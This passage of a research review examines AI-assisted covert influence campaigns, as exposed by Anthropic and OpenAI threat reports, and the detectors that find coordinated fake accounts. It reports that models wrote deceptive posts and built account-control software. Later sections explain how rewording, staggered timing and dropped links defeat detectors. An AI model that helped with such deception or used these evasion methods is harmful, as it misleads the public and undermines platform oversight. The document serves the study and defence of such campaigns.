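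In Malaysia, Claude helped build the software for controlling accounts and did not pose as voters. Once written, a program that controls a thousand accounts can run them without a language model. The Kenyan operator chose the topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into posts ready to copy. Both campaigns could leave the same traces on X as an older one.

The other four operations depended less on networks of fake accounts. One served a radio station in the Central African Republic and another Russian state media. Three Iranian propaganda institutions, which Anthropic treats as a single operation, used Claude for campaign plans and manuals as well as content. In Bangladesh, one person ran a highly automated operation that was more like a production line than a group of agents. This person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a script to produce false stories in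 fixed batches for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) described an even more limited use of AI. The company had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create the campaign's content.

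The Iranian operators used ChatGPT more directly, to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft emails offering them to editors under seven invented names. Small and medium-sized websites published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, but these attracted little engagement. OpenAI could not identify who was behind the campaign, though it looked like the work of a commercial firm.

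### The evidence that exposed them

Paperwork exposed more of these operations than posting patterns did. The Russian reports described a think tank called the Social Research Center, which the operators seem to have run through a fake persona named Mia Clark. OpenAI believes the center's staff in Latin America did not know they were working for a Russian group. An outsider studying their public posts might therefore have found researchers who sincerely believed in their work.

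Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who used X's country labels to check suspected Iranian accounts, said the Russians' reliance on AI "helped get them caught", according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Other operators were also careless. People at the three Iranian institutions repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their roles were. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group, probably working for a private Chinese technology company, that uploaded a document on its strategies for influencing public opinion.

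Researchers can also discover an operation through leaked documents, without help from a model provider. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University received internal files leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. The files describe using generative AI, including a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to create fake personas for campaigns in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They are good evidence of what GoLaxy was building, but company documents can exaggerate what a product does.

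Timing played its clearest role in the French case. On 11 September 2025, websites in the LKM network published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic treats this as a sign of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but says it identified the operator's Claude account through its continuing investigations in the region. It does not say that the timing started the investigation.

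Independent newspapers that use the same news agency could produce such a coincidence, so the websites' hosting was stronger evidence. About 70 apparently independent sites were registered from France within a ten-week period and ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment, which let investigators connect them to one operator.

The case also shows a gap in methods that look for shared links. If seventy websites each publish their own copy of a story, and each site's X account links only to its own copy, no two of those accounts have shared the same link. Only the accounts that spread the links further would produce co-actions. Comparing the articles' wording would be more useful. Another clue was that most of the commenting accounts had joined X in June or July 2025.

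Other operations also left public traces of coordination. On 4 June 2026, accounts in the Emirati network posted near-identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists, and the MEK-linked operation coordinated the posting schedules of its Instagram accounts. A researcher could look for either pattern with methods like those Pacheco and colleagues tested on images, hashtags and posting times. But Anthropic had access to the operators' instructions, and it does not report that it discovered the operations through these patterns.

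Anthropic found seven of the nine operations it describes through its own detections or investigations. The other two began with tips, one from OpenAI and one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic says planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing material produce signals its systems can detect, but it doesn't publish the precision or recall of those systems. Anthropic doesn't credit an automation score with the discovery in any of the nine case studies.

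### What a model provider can see

A model provider can see preparations that never become public. Anthropic banned an account whose user was building a commercial surveillance platform and had also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts. It found no evidence that anyone had used the fake accounts. Methods based on link sharing cannot detect accounts that have not yet shared anything.

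A provider can also see intent, which outsiders usually have to guess. The Kenyan operator told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people and not like a campaign, which is direct evidence of deception.

Even so, a provider can't treat every request for a batch of posts as a covert campaign. The same person used the same template to advertise Kenyan shops. Some of those ads were also disguised as ordinary users' posts, but an openly commercial campaign could involve very similar requests. The provider would have to consider what the user said the posts were for and, if possible, find out where they appeared.

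An AI provider can connect activity across platforms because it sees the content before anyone posts it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. For example, someone might use one conversation with a chatbot to request an Instagram post, ten replies on X and a TikTok script, all promoting the same false story. Meta could see the Instagram post and X could see the replies, but neither could see the conversation that links them.

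Providers also see only part of an operation. Anthropic says it loses visibility once an operation goes live, so it relies on public posts and information from other companies to find out what happened next. A provider may not see everything that went into the operation either. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts used to write material for a Russian campaign known as Stop News, but the people behind them also sought to use other companies' tools to make videos, and OpenAI could not confirm which models they eventually used.

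The provider cannot see an operation at all if the operator runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on private hardware, because the prompts, plans and drafts stay on the operator's computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Times that no company can shut such a system down. Operators can also remove safeguards that might make a model refuse a request, as Claude did when the operator in the Central African Republic wanted help naming real people as militants.

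An operator who chose an open-weight model may have used a cloud company that hosts it instead of running it privately, and that company may keep records of what its customers do. To get those records, investigators would have to know which company to ask, and it might be in a country that won't cooperate.

OpenAI and Anthropic can describe campaigns in unusual detail because the operators used the companies' models. The Times describes operators who used downloadable models and gave their agents much more independence. The best-documented campaigns are therefore probably the least like the fleets that most worry investigators.

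### What a platform can still see

An agent running on a private computer still has to log in to Instagram or X, so the platform can connect a fleet's accounts through shared devices, IP addresses or sign-up details, even if their posts have nothing in common.

Login records can also reveal that accounts have changed owners. If a thousand old accounts that had logged in from many different cities all move to one hosting company in the same week, a platform has good reason to investigate. Such records would be especially relevant if IntelEye did buy its accounts, as Sellek said. The change could be hard to spot from public posts, particularly if the accounts had posted little before.

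Accounts may also share a connection for innocent reasons. Students at one university may use the same IP address, and a marketing agency may manage many clients' accounts from one office. Personal agents will make this harder to sort out, since thousands of unrelated customers may log in through one company's servers. The platform would then need to distinguish a service with many independent users from an operator with many accounts.

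The operators in Malaysia evidently expected X to examine logins, because their software included features to disguise where the accounts connected from. Anthropic does not report how well these features worked. X has not said whether login records exposed its 200,000 accounts, though it probably checked them.

No single platform has access to all the records of an operation that spans several. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram but cannot access login records from TikTok or X. Companies partly compensate by exchanging information. For the French network, Anthropic offered its partners the full list of websites and accounts, along with the identifier of the shared deployment. A platform could use this list to search its own records for other accounts that share devices or addresses with the listed ones.

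### Reach is not influence

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but cautions that it is still unclear whether they influence public opinion. To find out, researchers would have to compare the views of people who saw the posts with those of similar people who did not, because counts of accounts, articles or followers don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

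The French network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic examined attracted little visible engagement. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before the network could build a real audience. It can't know how many readers the websites would have gained, so the low engagement is only limited evidence that such campaigns don't work.

Fake accounts can also distort the numbers researchers use to measure a campaign's success. The Malaysian software let its users set how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account. The software's dashboard recorded figures in the millions for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify them. Even if accurate, they might reflect only views by the operator's own machines.

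The Iranian fleet's 80,000 followers are better evidence of an audience, but a follower may never see a given post, and the Times's sources do not say how many of the followers were fake. Some people may also have followed the accounts because they already agreed with them, so the figure shows that the agents attracted attention but not that they persuaded anyone.

In OpenAI's second case, the same Iranian operation published articles and posted social media comments, so the two methods can be compared more directly than usual. OpenAI rated the articles 4 on the Breakout Scale and the comments 2. Linvill told NPR that AI had been valuable to the operators because the writing seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. NBC News reported that one outlet, the British-based Middle East Monitor, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

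OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations and finds that those that get their material into real media tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake accounts. Anthropic likewise found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material. Campaigns that can place articles or use a national broadcaster may also have more money and skilled staff, so the choice of medium may not explain the whole difference.

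The widest-reaching operation OpenAI has found was the Russian one, which it rated at 5. The operators claimed to have emailed schools from a fake address in the name of an education authority in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

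OpenAI warns that the same operators took credit for other events they had nothing to do with, so the operators' own reports are not reliable evidence of impact. The politician reacted publicly, but nobody can tell whether the reaction changed what voters believed. As described, the hoax also did not need a fleet of AI agents. It spread through a school and real news outlets, so a search for synchronised or automated accounts could easily have missed it.

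## What fails when agents vary their timing and content

Outside researchers look for accounts that act too much alike, but AI agents can vary their behavior. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that the accounts in a campaign can write in different voices and join a conversation at different times while promoting the same narrative. They built a simulator of such campaigns and ran it with up to 100,000 agents, but did not use it to test detectors. Other researchers have measured how much each signal weakens as timing and wording vary more.

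### How quickly a short window loses its matches

Suppose two accounts share the same link at independent, uniformly random times over a period T. The chance that the two shares fall within a time window w of each other is

P = 1 − (1 − w/T)²

The squared term is the chance that the shares are more than w apart. The table uses the 25-second cut-off that Broniatowski chose for Facebook and shows how many matches to expect if the two accounts have 20 links in common.

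| Period over which the accounts share each link | Chance of a match within 25 seconds | Expected matches from 20 links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 66% | 13 |
| 1 hour | 1.4% | 0.3 |
| 1 day | 0.06% | 0.01 |

The loss is even greater for methods that require repeated matches. In the 2018 Italian data, CooRnet connected two pages only if they had more than four near-simultaneous shares. Two pages with 20 links in common would almost always pass that test if they shared each link within the same minute, but would pass about seven times in a million if they spread their shares over an hour.

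A large group will still produce some near-simultaneous shares by chance. If 100 accounts share a link at random times over an hour, about 69 of the 4,950 pairs of accounts will share it within 25 seconds of each other. But the next link will mostly involve different pairs, so hardly any pair will build up a strong tie.

The formula assumes that nothing, such as breaking news or a shared timetable, pulls the two times together.

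An analyst can recover the lost matches by widening the window. For accounts that share over an hour, a 25-minute window restores the 66% chance, but it also matches far more unrelated accounts. If 1,000 unrelated accounts share a popular link at random times during one day, about 290 pairs will share it within 25 seconds of each other, and about 17,200 pairs will share it within 25 minutes.

### Windows from ten seconds to a day

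Panayiotou and colleagues measured this trade-off on 14 of the labelled influence operations that Seckin and colleagues collected. They connected accounts that reposted the same post within a time window, and tried seven lengths from 10 seconds to a day. They divided each network into groups with the Louvain algorithm and checked how many members of each group belonged to the campaign.

Precision was usually highest in the shortest windows and fell as the windows grew, because the groups then included more ordinary users who had reposted the same things. The researchers also measured how often each campaign was visible, counting it as visible when its accounts made up most of at least one group. Two campaigns, one from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates and the other from Ghana and Nigeria, were visible in more than 80% of windows even when the windows were short. An Armenian campaign and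 a Venezuelan one were almost never visible in short windows. Most others fell in between.

The precision figures cover only the windows in which a campaign was visible. At 10 seconds, the Armenian campaign was visible in only a few windows, so high precision there is weak evidence about the campaign as a whole. Identifying those windows also required the campaign labels.

Longer windows also create more work for an investigator. For one Chinese campaign, the average number of groups per window rose from about 3 with 10-second windows to 576 with one-day windows, while the groups stayed about the same size.

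Tools like CooRnet divide time into fixed blocks, so they can separate two posts made seconds apart. In the study, using overlapping windows to avoid this problem made little difference to precision or recall. However, the researchers merged each pair of neighbouring windows before looking for groups, which would already have reunited most of the separated posts. They acknowledge that this may have hidden some of the benefit of overlap. They also studied only reposts, and links may spread at a different pace.

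### Replacing the cut-off with a sliding scale

With a 25-second window, a gap of 24 seconds counts fully and a gap of 26 seconds counts for nothing. In the earlier of their two studies, Iannucci and colleagues let the evidence fade gradually instead. The strength of the tie between two accounts is

weight = Σ e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

Δt is the time between one account's action and the other's next action on the same item, n is the number of accounts that acted on the item, and β controls how quickly the evidence fades. The sum covers every item both accounts acted on.

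Suppose β is 1 per hour. If only two accounts share a link, it adds 0.98 to their tie when they share it a minute apart, 0.37 when they share it an hour apart, and 0.002 when they share it six hours apart. If 101 accounts share a link, it adds only 0.0098 to the tie between two that share it a minute apart. Sharing an obscure link an hour apart therefore adds 37 times as much to a tie as sharing a popular link a minute apart.

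The method puts each modality in its own layer with its own β, then looks for groups across all the layers. For each layer, it picks the β that divides the network most sharply into groups. This requires no labelled accounts, which is useful for finding new campaigns. But every account in the data influences this choice, so if a campaign is small, ordinary users' habits will probably determine β.

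This four-layer method ranked best of the 20 tested on the 26 influence operations. Its average rank was 3.12 on a version of precision that gives more weight to clusters with more campaign accounts. A method that looked for accounts mentioning the same people within fixed windows was close behind at 3.38, and it did better than the four-layer method when the researchers averaged six measures. For shared links alone, the sliding scale was only slightly better than fixed windows (9.54 against 9.96).

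With the four-layer method, the analyst also doesn't have to guess which time window will work, and a wrong guess can make detection worse. Methods based on accounts reposting each other very quickly had an average rank of 11.08 with a limit of 60 seconds, 12.77 with 30 seconds and 13.65 with 10 seconds.

The precision measure is more lenient than an investigator's standard would be, because it ignores clusters that contain no campaign accounts. A method could produce hundreds of clusters of innocent users without lowering its precision score. Recall was also low for the four-layer method's best clusters. The researchers suggest that combining layers may split a campaign that is intact in a single layer.

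### Unusual rhythms and changes in behaviour

Another approach is to look for accounts with unusual posting rhythms, even if no two of them post at the same time. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, call their version TENSOR. It has two parts:

1. A temporal point process, which is a model of when events happen, learns how likely an account is to post at each moment given its earlier posts. Most accounts in the data are ordinary, so posting times that are rare among ordinary users get a low probability and a high suspicion score.
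2. A language model reads the account's posts and their times, and judges whether the account belongs to an influence operation. The program converts its answer into a number T between 0 and 1, then multiplies the suspicion score by e^(T/0.5). An account with a T of 0.7 has its score raised 2.2 times as much as one with a T of 0.3.

The timing model scores each timeline separately, so it is closer to an automation score, although Liu and colleagues say it captures coordinated behaviour. It could flag a fleet that doesn't post in unison, but it could also flag a night-shift worker or a legitimate weather bot.

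TENSOR averaged 75% precision and 67% recall across five operations. For a Chinese campaign whose accounts made up less than 2% of the data, it still reached 84% precision, with 47% recall.

The researchers also tested the two parts separately, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. Timing alone scored 0.65, language alone 0.29, both together 0.72 and random guessing 0.23. Timing seems much harder to disguise than content, but the data may exaggerate the difference. Each campaign account had five to eight times as many posts as an ordinary account, because the dataset contains the full history of campaign accounts but only selected days for ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues limited campaign accounts to 100 posts a day to reduce this bias, but a timing model could still learn to recognise timelines with missing days. They also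 used labelled accounts to set the threshold for precision and recall.

Changes in accounts' behaviour can help reveal coordination. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) turned each account's actions into a string of symbols, such as one letter for a post and another for a reply. They divided the string into sessions and measured how much each session differed from the one before. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change by similar amounts, though the amounts varied between campaigns.

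A classifier using these changes averaged an F1 score of 0.88 across 32 campaigns. It was trained on other accounts from the same campaign, so the test shows that it can find more members once investigators have identified some, but not that it can find an unknown campaign.

### Which signals survive rewording

A language model can easily express the same message in different words, which defeats any search for identical text. Comparing links or hashtags still works if the reworded posts have them in common. The accounts may also reveal coordination by repeatedly reposting the same people or making the same claims.

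Ariyarathne and colleagues tested three existing methods on fox8, the botnet that used ChatGPT to write its posts. Matching hashtags found only 21% of its accounts, but comparing retweets or activity times found nearly all of them. The test was probably too easy, though. The human accounts came from datasets that researchers had compiled years earlier, and if their posts were equally old, these accounts would rarely have retweeted the same things as the bots or been active at the same times.

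*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes accounts that shared the same videos with different AI voiceovers, probably to avoid detection. They still posted at nearly the same times and used identical sequences of hashtags. But the researchers found the accounts through those hashtags, so they could not have found a network that also varied its hashtags.

### Planted campaigns on Telegram

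The most direct test of these signals is *TeleTwin*, in which Despoina Antonakaki and Sotiris Ioannidis added invented campaigns to real Telegram data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran, among other topics. A language model wrote the posts for 5, 10 or 20 additional channels. Each had ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus one or four posts promoting a fictional story. The researchers never published these posts on Telegram.

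They knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign, so they could measure how well five detectors worked:

- The first looked for identical text within an hour.
- The second looked for the same link within an hour.
- The third looked for channels that posted in the same two-minute blocks more often than their activity levels would predict.
- The fourth looked for similar wording within six hours.
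- The fifth looked for similar meaning within six hours, using a program that can match an English post with its Russian translation.

The table gives each detector's AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. "Together" means the channels posted within five minutes of a set time, and "spread out" means they posted over six hours. Each campaign had ten channels.

| Campaign | Identical text | Same link | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
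|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied, spread out | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two languages, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out, vaguer story, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

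Each of the three traditional signals worked only while the agents kept doing what it measures. Rewording the posts made the search for identical text useless but did not affect the synchrony signal, while spreading the posts out made the synchrony signal useless but did not affect the text search.

The shared link is an exception, because it exposed the campaign even when the posts were reworded and spread out. The window formula helps explain why. Two shares at random times over six hours have a 31% chance of falling within an hour of each other, so two channels with 56 campaign posts each over two weeks would match about 17 times. With two-minute blocks, the expected number is 0.3.

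The link test was also easier than real detection, because the links pointed to invented addresses that no ordinary channel could have shared. A campaign that links to a popular news site would be much harder to distinguish from the site's readers.

Searching for similar meaning looks almost perfect, but the posts were spread over six hours, the same length as the detector's window. The detector could therefore compare every campaign post with all the other versions of the same message. The study doesn't show how well this search would work over longer delays.

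### Why quiet campaigns are harder to find

The meaning detector had trouble when each channel published only one campaign post a day. Its AUC was high, at 0.94, but only one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In a harder version, where each channel also told the story in its own voice, the AUC was 0.87 and the top ten usually contained no campaign channels.

A channel's score falls when campaign posts make up less of its output. The detector measures the tie between two channels by dividing their number of matching posts by the square root of the product of their total posts. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Suppose each campaign post matches one post from every other campaign channel. If each of these channels publishes 14 posts a day, including four for the campaign, each tie is 4/14, or 0.29, and the score is 1.43. With one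 campaign post among 11, the score is 0.45. About a tenth of the ordinary channels in a similar sample scored 0.44 or more, because they covered the same events or relied on the same news agencies.

Lowering the threshold catches more of the campaign but also flags more ordinary channels. To find eight of the ten campaign channels in the harder version, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary ones, or about 32 of 195. Its precision would then be about 20%, even though campaign channels made up 5% of the total, probably a far larger share than on most of Telegram.

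The false positives were spread unevenly across political groups. The detector flagged 30% of channels about alternative geopolitics, 29% of those that compile open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The wording detector had a different bias, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the war between Israel and Iran. The percentages for Israeli channels are rough because there were so few, but a platform that acted on such scores could silence some communities much more than others.

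### When language models write the background too

The researchers also built a simulation of Telegram in which a language model imitated 100 real channels. They gave the model each channel's description, eight of its posts and information about its usual activity. They also replayed real messages from 20 state-affiliated channels so that the simulated channels had news to react to.

The simulation was realistic in some ways. Its daily number of posts about the conflict correlated with the real number at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the better of two simple statistical models. When war broke out between Israel and Iran, the simulated channels posted more about it without being told to. But their volume only doubled, while the real volume rose more than tenfold. A classifier also easily distinguished simulated posts from real ones, with an AUC of 0.96.

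None of the five detectors could reliably find a campaign in the simulation. The meaning detector, which had been perfect on a similar campaign in the real data, had an AUC of about 0.6. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones.

This was mainly because the simulated channels were too similar to each other. The median ordinary simulated channel scored 6.1 for similarity, against 0.14 for real channels. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than in the first test, which diluted their campaign posts. By the same rough calculation as before, the campaign would add only about 0.4 to each channel's score, which is small compared with 6.1.

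TeleTwin warns that real platforms may become more like its simulation as people use language models to write their posts. This is possible, but a single model wrote the posts for every channel in the simulation. Real users choose between many models, give them different instructions, and often still write for themselves. The result is therefore stronger evidence against testing detectors on simulated platforms than against using them on real ones.

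A campaign that persuades people can also be harder to separate from its audience. In some runs, ordinary simulated channels followed the campaign's channels and began to repeat its story in their own words. In each of two runs, the meaning detector flagged about 65 ordinary channels. Of these, 11 resembled the campaign because they had repeated its story, which they may have believed.

### Agents that coordinate without a script

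In other simulations, agents with a common goal have been easy to tell apart from ordinary ones. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary agents, all running on the same language model. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, but received no instructions on how to coordinate.

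The researchers tried three arrangements, running each three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also made suggestions every five rounds, and another agent combined these into a shared strategy.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
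| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of text | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

The agents coordinated even when they didn't know who their teammates were. If they had reposted other agents at random, only about 18% of their reposts would have gone to teammates. Knowing their teammates' names affected whom the agents reposted nearly as much as sharing a strategy did. An investigator who looks only for signs of central planning, such as a common timetable, could miss this kind of fleet.

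The setup may have made the campaign agents unusually easy to recognise. They had almost identical instructions, while the ordinary agents had varied personalities based on real Twitter users and were evenly split between supporters and opponents of the campaign's views. This may explain why the campaign's text stood out here but not in the simulated Telegram, where ordinary channels reacted similarly to the same news.

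Orlando and colleagues did not test a detector, so there is no precision or recall to report. Because their simulation ran in rounds, it can't show whether agents would post within seconds of each other. Campaign agents made up a fifth of the population, a much larger share than an investigator could expect to find on a real platform.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, for four signs that the same operator controlled several agents: duplicate posts, activity in the same ten-minute windows, names that differed only by a number, and agents replying to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7% showed at least one sign. The most closely synchronised pair were active together in 61 of 64 windows.

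Without records of who ran the agents, nobody can say how many of these suspicions were correct or how many fleets showed none of the signs.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses a test that doesn't depend on agents posting at the same moment. If several agents comment on the same posts independently, the gaps between their comments should follow an exponential distribution, whereas a script would tend to produce gaps of similar length. Two accounts that always post 40 minutes apart would therefore look suspicious, even though a 25-second window would miss them.

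### Is timing too easy to change?

Yunkang Yang, Broniatowski and colleagues criticised methods that rely mainly on timing because operators can easily change when their accounts post. TeleTwin's results support this criticism, since synchrony was useless for detecting coordination once the posts were spread out. Its researchers go further and say that rewording posts, staggering them and removing links takes an operator no effort.

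TeleTwin measured only the effect on detection, however, and did not compare how far synchronised and unsynchronised campaigns spread. Operators may make their accounts post together because a burst of activity can make a message look popular and lead a platform's recommendation system to show it to more people. The TikTok study explains the synchronised posts it found this way. If so, a campaign that gives up synchrony may also lose some of its audience.

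Real operators have continued to synchronise their accounts and websites after adopting AI. The French network that used Claude to write articles published nearly identical stories on several sites within three minutes. The TikTok accounts varied their voiceovers but not their posting times. Their operators may not have expected anyone to check, or may have found it easier to automate the writing than to reorganise the schedule.

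The statistical evidence that most campaigns are synchronised is weaker than it looks. In Ariyarathne and colleagues' test on 32 older campaigns, a method based on synchronised activity had an average F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.56 for hashtags and 0.53 for retweets. But half of the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign, so flagging every account would have scored 0.67. The activity method's recall was 95% and its precision was 64%, which implies that it flagged roughly half of the ordinary accounts. If 1% of accounts had belonged to a campaign, its precision would have been below 2% at the same error rates.

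Panayiotou and colleagues' results are probably a better guide, because they show how much campaigns differ. Some campaigns were visible in most of the short windows, and others in almost none. But Twitter had caught all of them, so tightly synchronised campaigns could be rarer among those it missed.
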